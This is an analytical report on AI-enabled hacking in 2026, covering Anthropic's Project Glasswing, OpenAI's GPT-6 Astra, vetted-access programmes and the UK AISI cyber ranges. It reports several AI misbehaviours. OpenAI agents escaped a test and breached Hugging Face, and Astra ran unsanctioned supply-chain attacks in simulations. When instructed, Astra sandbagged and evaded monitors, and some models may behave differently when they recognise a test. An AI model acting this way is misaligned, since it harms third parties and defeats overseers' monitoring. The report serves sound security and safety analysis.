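Anthropic did not attribute GTG-10007 to the Chinese state, although the group collected material that matched state intelligence priorities. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month.

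The activist's campaign is better evidence than GTG-1002 for the prediction about less experienced groups, because one person got into a third of the targets with help from a publicly available framework for AI hacking agents. But the activist also wrote custom software and may already have been skilled, so it is unclear how much of the success came from AI.

OpenAI also bans accounts, and it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that these included Chinese-language accounts whose users wanted help with phishing and malware, and that a likely Russian propaganda operation had resurfaced.

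Several of OpenAI's 2026 cases concern propaganda rather than intrusions. In June it announced that it had banned two groups of accounts, probably from China (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). In August it announced that it had banned accounts in Russia that promoted a supposed expert institute (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

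Google's findings changed during the autumn. In early September its researchers wrote that they had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild", as Help Net Security reported. A China-linked espionage group had tried to use Gemini to design an automated hacking framework, but Google disabled the group's assets, and the group never got beyond trying to build it. Iran's APT42 had used Gemini to develop attack infrastructure, according to ynet's *גוגל* (in Hebrew), and Google blocked the accounts involved.

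Ten weeks later, the November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Google's researchers had now identified a framework that analysed and exploited vulnerabilities without human involvement, and they linked it to activity against French websites, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. They also found hackers using AI to compare software before and after a patch, work out which flaw the patch had fixed, and build an exploit to use against anyone who had not installed it.

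John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said attackers were still mostly going after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. An organisation that takes a month to install a patch may therefore spend most of that month exposed to a working exploit.

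## Project Glasswing: giving defenders a hacking-capable model first

The hackers in those cases mostly used models that anyone could pay for. By spring 2026 Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and chose not to sell it to the public. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software before criminals and spies got anything comparable.

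### What the model could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of tests at Anthropic. The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection, asked the model to find a vulnerability and left it to work. Different copies of the model started on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

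The model reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

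Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's skill at turning flaws into working exploits, which *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. In one comparison, the researchers asked models to exploit flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, then on general sale, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 took control of none.

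Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Novices in the laboratory trial, by contrast, gained little from chatbots. The difference may be because a model can run an exploit to check whether it works, but could not handle the novices' cell cultures.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and outsiders could check few of the results at first because fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws had patches and the company kept the unpatched ones secret. It published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some reports so that it could later prove it had held them in April. The researchers concentrated on memory errors, which a tool can confirm automatically, so the tests are less informative about flaws that depend on how a program is meant to behave. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals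 Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

### Who received it

Anthropic named twelve launch partners: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Partners could use the model on their own software and on open-source software.

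Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use of the model. It also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements first, because an intruder in a partner's network might otherwise reach the model.

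In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. Glasswing therefore gave defenders a temporary head start. Its value depends on how fast attackers and defenders find flaws and how long repairs take.

### The race to find a flaw

In a simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, attackers and defenders search independently for the same flaw in a widely used program. Each side finds it at a random time, at a constant average rate of *a* = 0.1 a year for attackers and *d* = 0.3 a year for defenders. Working alone, attackers would need ten years on average, and defenders a little over three.

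If attackers find a flaw at rate *a* and defenders find it at rate *d*, the chance that attackers find it first is *a* / (*a* + *d*). With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, that is 25 per cent. If an AI model makes only the defenders ten times faster, the chance falls to 0.1 / 3.1, or 3.2 per cent. If the model speeds up both sides tenfold, the chance stays at 25 per cent, because only the ratio of the two rates matters.

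Even if defenders find the flaw first, the chance that attackers also find it before a patch is ready is 1 − e^(−*at*), where *t* is the time in years needed to produce the patch. For a delay of 0.1 year, or about five weeks, this is 1 per cent at the attackers' old speed and 9.5 per cent at their new speed.

| Who has the faster model | Attackers find the flaw first | Attackers find it during the patch delay, if defenders were first | Attackers know of it before the patch, in total |
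|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 1% | 25.7% |
| Defenders only | 3.2% | 1% | 4.2% |
| Both sides | 25% | 9.5% | 32.1% |

When both sides have the model, defenders are therefore worse off than when neither does, unless they also repair faster. They would have to cut the repair delay from about five weeks to under four days to bring the 9.5 per cent back to 1. But if attackers find the flaw first, they have less time to use it in secret, because defenders take four months on average to find it too, instead of more than three years.

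In the same model, if defenders alone have the faster AI model for six months before attackers get it too, the chance that attackers find the flaw first is about 8 per cent. With a lead of a year it is about 4 per cent. Much of the benefit comes early because fast defenders soon find most of the flaws that already exist. The lead does not help with flaws that programmers introduce after it ends, although defenders can search new code before they release it.

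The assumption of independent searches no longer holds once the maker publishes a patch, because attackers can then compare the old and new versions to work out the flaw. Google's researchers found hackers using AI to do this in 2026. The 9.5 per cent covers only the period when the flaw is secret, and the danger may be much greater for an owner who delays installing the patch.

### Whether the partners found more flaws

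Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tested the effect of Glasswing using public records of disclosed software flaws. He compared the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms, which could not join because Anthropic's terms exclude companies based in or controlled from China or Russia. Adding Russian firms to the comparison barely changed the result, since the nine in the sample had published only ten flaws between them.

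Mosk's data cover the six months before the launch and the six months after it. He assumes that, without Glasswing, disclosures by the two groups would have grown by the same proportion, and he attributes any extra growth among the partners to the model. Two checks support this assumption. The groups' trends did not differ significantly in the months before the partners got access, and when Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

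The partners' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to those of the Chinese firms. Each partner had averaged 29 flaws a month before the launch, so this amounts to about 36 more. The raw average rose further, to about 116 a month, but most of that increase came from Google and Microsoft. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the partners were not just reporting more trivial ones. The number that a partner's own staff found rose from about four a month to 32. The usual wait between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the partners were finding new flaws rather than releasing a backlog.

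The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. Against 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, the rise was only about 40 per cent, and one of Mosk's two statistical tests could not rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level. He ended that comparison in May because some of the 26 might have joined in June.

Some of the 26 in the comparison group may have had the model even earlier, since Anthropic never named the 40-odd additional organisations it admitted at the launch. Cloudflare, one of the 26, had already used it to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). If others in the group also had access, the 40 per cent figure is too low.

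Disclosure counts also miss flaws that a company fixes privately. Mosk's data contain no disclosed flaws for Cloudflare in April or May and about one a month over the summer, but the company runs much of its software on its own servers, so it can probably repair most flaws without announcing them.

The figure of 120 per cent may also be too high because the Chinese firms were shut out of every Anthropic model, including Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released to its other customers in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from that month, the part he attributed to Mythos Preview fell to about 63 per cent. The split is uncertain because the partners were already trying Mythos Preview in March. His results make it likely that access to the model raised disclosures substantially, but they do not settle whether it doubled them.

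### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

Publishing more flaws could show attackers where to look. To check for this, Mosk used two catalogues of flaws that hackers are known to have exploited, one from the US government and one from the security company VulnCheck. The table shows how the share of partners' flaws that came under attack changed relative to each comparison group, in percentage points.

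| Share of partners' disclosed flaws | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month of publication | Down 0.9 from 1.4% | Down 0.6 from 1.6%, not significant |
| Exploited within three months | Down 0.8 from 1.7%, not significant | Down 1.2 from 1.9% |
| Already exploited when published (zero-days) | Down 0.8 from 1.2%, a fall of about 70% | Down 0.9 from 1.4%, a fall of about 60% |

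The 70 per cent fall in zero-day exploitation is a fall in the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited. The number of exploited flaws did not change. The partners had been disclosing about 380 flaws a month, of which about 6.5, or 1.7 per cent, were attacked within three months. If disclosures double and the number exploited stays at 6.5, the share halves without making anyone safer.

Mosk calls the decline suggestive and attributes it to dilution, since the flaws a model finds by reading code are mostly ones that nobody is exploiting yet. In his main period, only eight flaws in Chinese products were attacked within three months of publication, compared with 59 in the partners' products. These counts are large enough to rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners' products, but too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

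Glasswing could still have prevented attacks that the data do not yet show. Before the launch, attackers had already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The partners also disclose only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect within half a year. The study does show that the extra disclosures did not set off a surge of attacks. That was a real danger, because the new flaws scored as high as the old ones on a standard system for predicting exploitation.

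### Outside researchers move elsewhere

Large software companies also rely on independent researchers, who search for flaws and often earn a bounty for each valid report. These researchers did not receive Mythos Preview and had to compete with companies that had it. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Researchers were no less likely to remain active.

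This could benefit software that the model had not reached, since experienced people were now searching it for flaws. But the effect per person is small. Researchers who had done more than half of their work on partners' code reported about one fewer flaw there every two years. Their reports on that code had already been declining slowly before the launch, which may explain part of the drop.

Outsiders' reports to the partners roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Mosk does not establish why these newcomers arrived, but publicly available AI tools may have made it easier to start looking for flaws.

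### The load on volunteer maintainers

Separately from its partners, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security specialists had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed about 91 per cent as real flaws, but only 62 per cent as high or critical.

Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, 75 of which had patches. Anthropic explained that most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before a flaw becomes public, and that some projects may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But it also acknowledged that it was adding to the load on an overworked system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

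A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. In the race described earlier, attackers with an equally fast model would have just under a 4 per cent chance of finding the flaw in that time. However, the average can only include patched flaws, and 455 of the 530 were still unpatched.

Checking the reports is a large part of the work. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings and described one case that included three false alarms, one bug with no security effect and one real vulnerability. One case is too little to estimate the overall error rate, but it is an example of what maintainers have to sort through. Even when a report is correct, they have to answer questions such as whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and whether somebody had already reported it. Maintainers were also receiving many poor reports that other people had produced with AI.

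Companies that repair their own code move faster because they do not have to persuade a volunteer maintainer to accept the fix. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Mosk likewise found that the partners fixed flaws as quickly as before. He looked at flaws that outsiders had reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it told the maker about each flaw and when the maker shipped a fix. His estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. The security teams behind Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu also passed on the partners' fixes as fast as before, usually within a day.

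These measures cover only flaws that had been fixed and disclosed. Anthropic and its partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Many of the rest were probably waiting for someone to verify or repair them. The number of known but unrepaired flaws can therefore grow even while published repairs look as fast as usual. Mosk also could not observe whether customers installed the patches.

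Anthropic's spending initially favoured finding flaws over fixing them. Its free credits were worth up to 25 times its cash donations. Maintainers can use credits to draft patches, but credits do not pay for the hours spent reviewing them. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and deploying the patches.

### Whether defenders need tools that can attack

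Glasswing conflicts with Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 rule that research should stick to "clearly defensive" tools, because Mythos Preview builds exploits as well as finding flaws.

The opposite position, which *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* sets out, begins with a trade-off like the one that Brundage and colleagues described in 2018, between crude attacks on many targets and careful attacks on a few. An AI agent can tailor its attack to each target at little extra cost, and it does not need to succeed often. For illustration, suppose each attempt costs £65, which is what the UK's National Cyber Security Centre estimated for one run of a public model through a simulated company network. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, each victim would cost the criminal £6,500, far less than many ransoms. (No public model had completed that simulation, so the success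 rate is a guess.)

The paper also argues that a developer's safeguards cannot stop such criminals for long, because they can run open-weight models and strip out the refusals, so defenders must expect attacks and learn how they will happen. A tool that can attack shows which flaws a criminal could use, out of the long list that a detection-only tool produces.

A maintainer with hundreds of reports needs to know which flaws to fix first, and fewer than 2 per cent of those disclosed by Glasswing's partners came under attack within three months. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how much damage it allows. But a thief would also want a collection of exploits or a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws, so Hendrycks and Mazeika's concern about stolen AI applies to the files these models produce as well as to their weights.

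The main objection to the 2022 rule is that general coding models learn to find flaws anyway, and Carlini and colleagues provide evidence for it. They say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack, and that its hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made it better at writing patches. If this is right, a rule that excludes models that can hack also excludes the best tools for fixing flaws.

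Carlini and colleagues also compare language models to fuzzers, which helped attackers, as people had feared, but are now a standard part of defence. They expect language models to follow the same path eventually, because defenders can use them to remove flaws before releasing new code. They accept that attackers may have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly.

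The comparison with fuzzers is only partly reassuring, because turning a fuzzer's crash into an exploit takes a skilled person, whereas Mythos Preview can do much of that work itself. Mosk's study cannot settle the dispute either. The partners received the whole model, so their results cannot show how much of the gain came from finding flaws and how much from exploiting them.

The evidence supports giving defenders strong flaw-finding models. The evidence that they need a model that can link several exploits into a complete attack, the ability that worried Anthropic most, is much weaker. A developer can limit that ability without a separate model by blocking some requests depending on who is asking. Anthropic moved in this direction in October, when it divided its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access and transferred the Glasswing members to the level called Specialized Access.

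### Unequal access

Project Glasswing's launch partners were all American, and most were among the richest companies in the world. Independent researchers, most small firms and every Chinese and Russian company had to use weaker tools. Mosk notes that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working exploits. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, released in July, did better but was still well behind the leading American models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Mosk compares Anthropic's access terms to an export control, although a private company wrote them.

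Organisations without access to the model also benefit from it. When Microsoft or Google fixes a flaw, every user who installs the update is safer, including a hospital that could not have run the model itself. Giving the model to everyone would also have given it to attackers, and defenders would have lost their head start.

Software that no partner makes benefits much less from the arrangement. The Chinese products in Mosk's sample include many home routers, whose flaws criminals exploit to build networks of hijacked devices. If the partners' products become harder to attack, some criminals may turn to these products instead, as the outside researchers moved to other code. Mosk did not test whether attackers have done so.

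A government can also interrupt access that a company has granted. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Anthropic extended Glasswing abroad, the US Commerce Department required it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners working legally in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* says reports suggested that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

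On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. The more widely used model returned to international customers on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Businesses in allied countries that had built the models into their work had received no warning and usually had no legal remedy. France's president said European governments could not rely on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

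*Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that few countries can afford to train their own frontier model. It recommends that the others negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. It also urges them to keep investing in basic security, because the AI-assisted attacks seen so far have relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Organisations can fix these without access to Mythos Preview.

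## GPT-6 Astra: restricting a model rated a critical cyber risk

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and chose who could use it. Five months later, OpenAI widely released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that it rated a critical cyber risk. The release included safeguards meant to block the most dangerous uses, and OpenAI reserved fuller access for vetted security professionals.

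### The Critical threshold

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, which ties the precautions it takes to the risks a model presents. In cybersecurity the framework has a High level, which OpenAI first applied to a model in February 2026, and above it a Critical level. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". (A hardened system is one that its owners have deliberately made difficult to attack.)
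- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on a hardened target when a person gives it only a broad goal.

A model could meet the exploit-building condition without entering a network, while the complete-attack condition covers the whole intrusion. The wording includes no number for "many" or standard for "hardened", so the rating depends partly on OpenAI's judgement.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. Although OpenAI had not established that Astra had these capabilities, it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. These requirements included isolated test environments,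 limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met its threshold for critical cyber risk, the first of its models to do so. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the test supplies known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with patches for them and debugging tools. The score therefore does not show that Astra can break into any given browser.

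Astra's training data might also have included some of those flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also linked several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from ordinary user rights to full control. These results are relevant to the exploit-building condition, but they cover only one browser and one operating system, and the condition requires "many" systems. OpenAI named neither product, so outsiders could not check the claim.

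### What the public version blocks

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its safeguards address both malicious people using the model to attack others and the model taking harmful actions that its user never authorised.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests for help with hacking. Attackers try to get round refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. In OpenAI's tests with such prompts, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten different prompts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, that chance would be above 99 per cent.

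Refusals only slow down a persistent attacker, but repeated attempts leave a record. OpenAI also runs classifiers, some of which examine the model's internal computations rather than its text. For accounts that look risky, it monitors a longer stretch of activity and makes the model refuse a wider range of requests. These measures make it harder for an attacker to split an operation into innocent-looking pieces.

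These measures most affect security professionals without special access, because they make the same requests as attackers. Many defenders already faced high refusal rates from the leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security.

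### Harm that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion is a borderline case of misuse because no one had deliberately directed the agents to carry it out.

OpenAI changed Astra's safeguards because of the July attack, although Astra took no part in it. The company added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and stops anything that looks unauthorised. If the monitor halts a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If a company's own program is using Astra through the API, a halted task ends there, so a false alarm could end a job that had been running for hours.

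The monitor relies partly on the reasoning that Astra writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this reasoning has become less informative, because Astra has more control over what it writes there than GPT-5.6 Sol had and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. Ordinary users give no such instruction, but the monitor may still become less useful as models become more capable and OpenAI's need for it grows.

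A model that stays within its limits would rarely trigger the monitor. To test whether Astra does so, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation that the July agents had been taking, and added decoy targets (honeypots) that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

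On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published less reassuring results from its own simulations. Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of shortcut without learning to respect limits in general. AISI's result deserves more weight in predicting how Astra will behave in new situations, because OpenAI built its test around an incident it already knew about.

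### Daybreak and vetted defenders

Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions through Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI launched it in May with three levels of access to GPT-5.5, according to CyberScoop, and reorganised it into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and responding to intrusions. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, and also lets users test whether a flaw can be exploited.

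According to OpenAI, individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue, and a company's administrator must approve its application. Members may work only on systems they have permission to test. Some security firms also build the models into their own products, so their customers can benefit without applying.

Vetting deters attackers who need to stay anonymous, and it makes abuse easier to trace. It is less effective against an approved employee who turns criminal or a thief who takes over an approved account. It also takes up honest applicants' time, which is probably a bigger burden for a lone researcher than for a large security company.

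Even approved defenders have limited access. Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model can still refuse some requests that would help attackers as well as defenders, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. When OpenAI released Astra, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and Blue members were to get access later.

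Some researchers say that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The complaint is partly fair, since criminals can use those models without being vetted. But open-weight models are weaker than Astra, so lifting the limits for everyone would give criminals a better tool than they have now. There is a stronger argument for vetting applicants faster and refusing fewer requests from those who pass.

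### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help write fixes. OpenAI rated it Critical too, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI released it first to selected Red customers, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Mozilla, and planned to extend it to the rest of the tier within weeks.

On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 48.5 per cent of the flaws, against 42.4 per cent for Astra and 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high-severity. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, told Help Net Security (*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026) that several generations of leading models had already searched the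 browser.

In Firefox, a stronger model found flaws that weaker ones had missed. A defender who has searched thoroughly with one generation of models may therefore still be exposed to an attacker who has the next. This complicates the simple picture of a race between attackers and defenders, in which fast defenders soon find most of the existing flaws.

The researchers also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. TechCrunch put the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, and ENTER.CO reports that it took 30 hours.

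Repairs take longer than that. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches. Press accounts disagree about how far repairs had progressed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported that every flaw had already been patched, while CNA reported that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. CNA's account is more plausible because Glasswing's open-source findings waited a long time for repair. OpenAI also announced $1 billion in support for defenders, particularly those who protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

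Customers of GPT-6 Cyber face tighter controls than ordinary users. By default, OpenAI accepts their requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen password is not enough to gain access. It also blocks high-risk activity, especially against power plants and water systems. This helps stop saboteurs but could also obstruct the engineers who have to test these facilities.

A test by the security company Dragos showed why the block matters. Dragos tested an OpenAI model on a simulated power plant with almost no instructions. The model identified the machines that ran the plant and found two zero-days in software that manages protective relays, the devices that cut the power when they detect a fault. Rob Lee, Dragos's chief AI officer, concluded that attackers need less and less skill to survey a target before an attack.

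In honeypot tests without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the out-of-scope decoy alone 99.93 per cent of the time, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The remaining 0.07 per cent, or seven tests in every ten thousand, could still matter if thousands of agents run at once. The score may also overstate the model's restraint. CyberScoop reported that the model's training included a simulation modelled on the July incident, so a similar test may partly measure familiarity. Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's cyber preparedness work, admitted that the model might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

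### Irregular's tests

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, tested Astra on software and hardware that people use. Its main test, FrontierCyber, gives a model an objective, with no planted flaw or known way in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Difficulty of the challenge | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
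|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None | None |

Astra found zero-days in widely used software, including one in a popular database program that let an attacker run commands on the server. It also exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines hostile web pages. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

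That seems at odds with OpenAI's Critical rating, which is about hardened targets, and with the browser attack in OpenAI's own assessment, which escaped the sandbox. The two companies may have used different targets or given the model different amounts of time and help. Neither published enough detail to compare the tests, so the rating looks more like a cautious judgment than a settled measurement.

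Irregular also tested how well the models avoid detection, and Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. But on ten longer scenarios that require a model to plan and complete a whole operation, the average success rate rose from 27 per cent for Sol to 59 per cent for Astra. If this pattern holds outside the tests, defenders who watch their networks closely have lost less ground than those who rely mainly on keeping intruders out.

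### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network with a deliberately planted route to the target. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-stage attack simulations, which suggests that the ability was not unique to Anthropic's models.

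AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines.

AISI planted no route to the target. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (in Spanish). AISI expected no public model to solve the range in 2026.

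The models started with a computer on the network and no passwords. AISI asked them, without giving hints, to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research systems. An intruder can reuse this scrambled form to gain control. AISI published the results on 1 December, including those of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested before OpenAI released the model in mid-November.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
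|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

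The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would also succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. The difference between 78 and 100 per cent hardly matters to an attacker, because at the median price of $168 per attempt, a hundred attempts would cost under $17,000.

### Why a cyber range is not a real network

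AISI tested the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what Astra could do if someone removed or bypassed them, not what ordinary customers can do with it. OpenAI responded that the public version has stricter limits and that access to its cyber functions requires separate vetting, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* (in Ukrainian).

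The range also had no person or AI system to investigate alarms or disconnect machines, though its automated defences could block some actions. In a real company, a watchful security team would have many chances to intervene during a 15-hour intrusion, but a team that doesn't check alerts over the weekend may miss an attack that starts on Friday evening.

The most serious flaw in the test was a wrongly configured router, which let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting computer. AISI had meant them to break into the outward-facing machines first and then work inwards. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". They still had no passwords, so most of the work remained, but the test shows little about whether they could have got in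 from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

The result still has some value despite the error, because real intruders often start with access inside a network and real companies also misconfigure routers. AISI's own review had missed the error.

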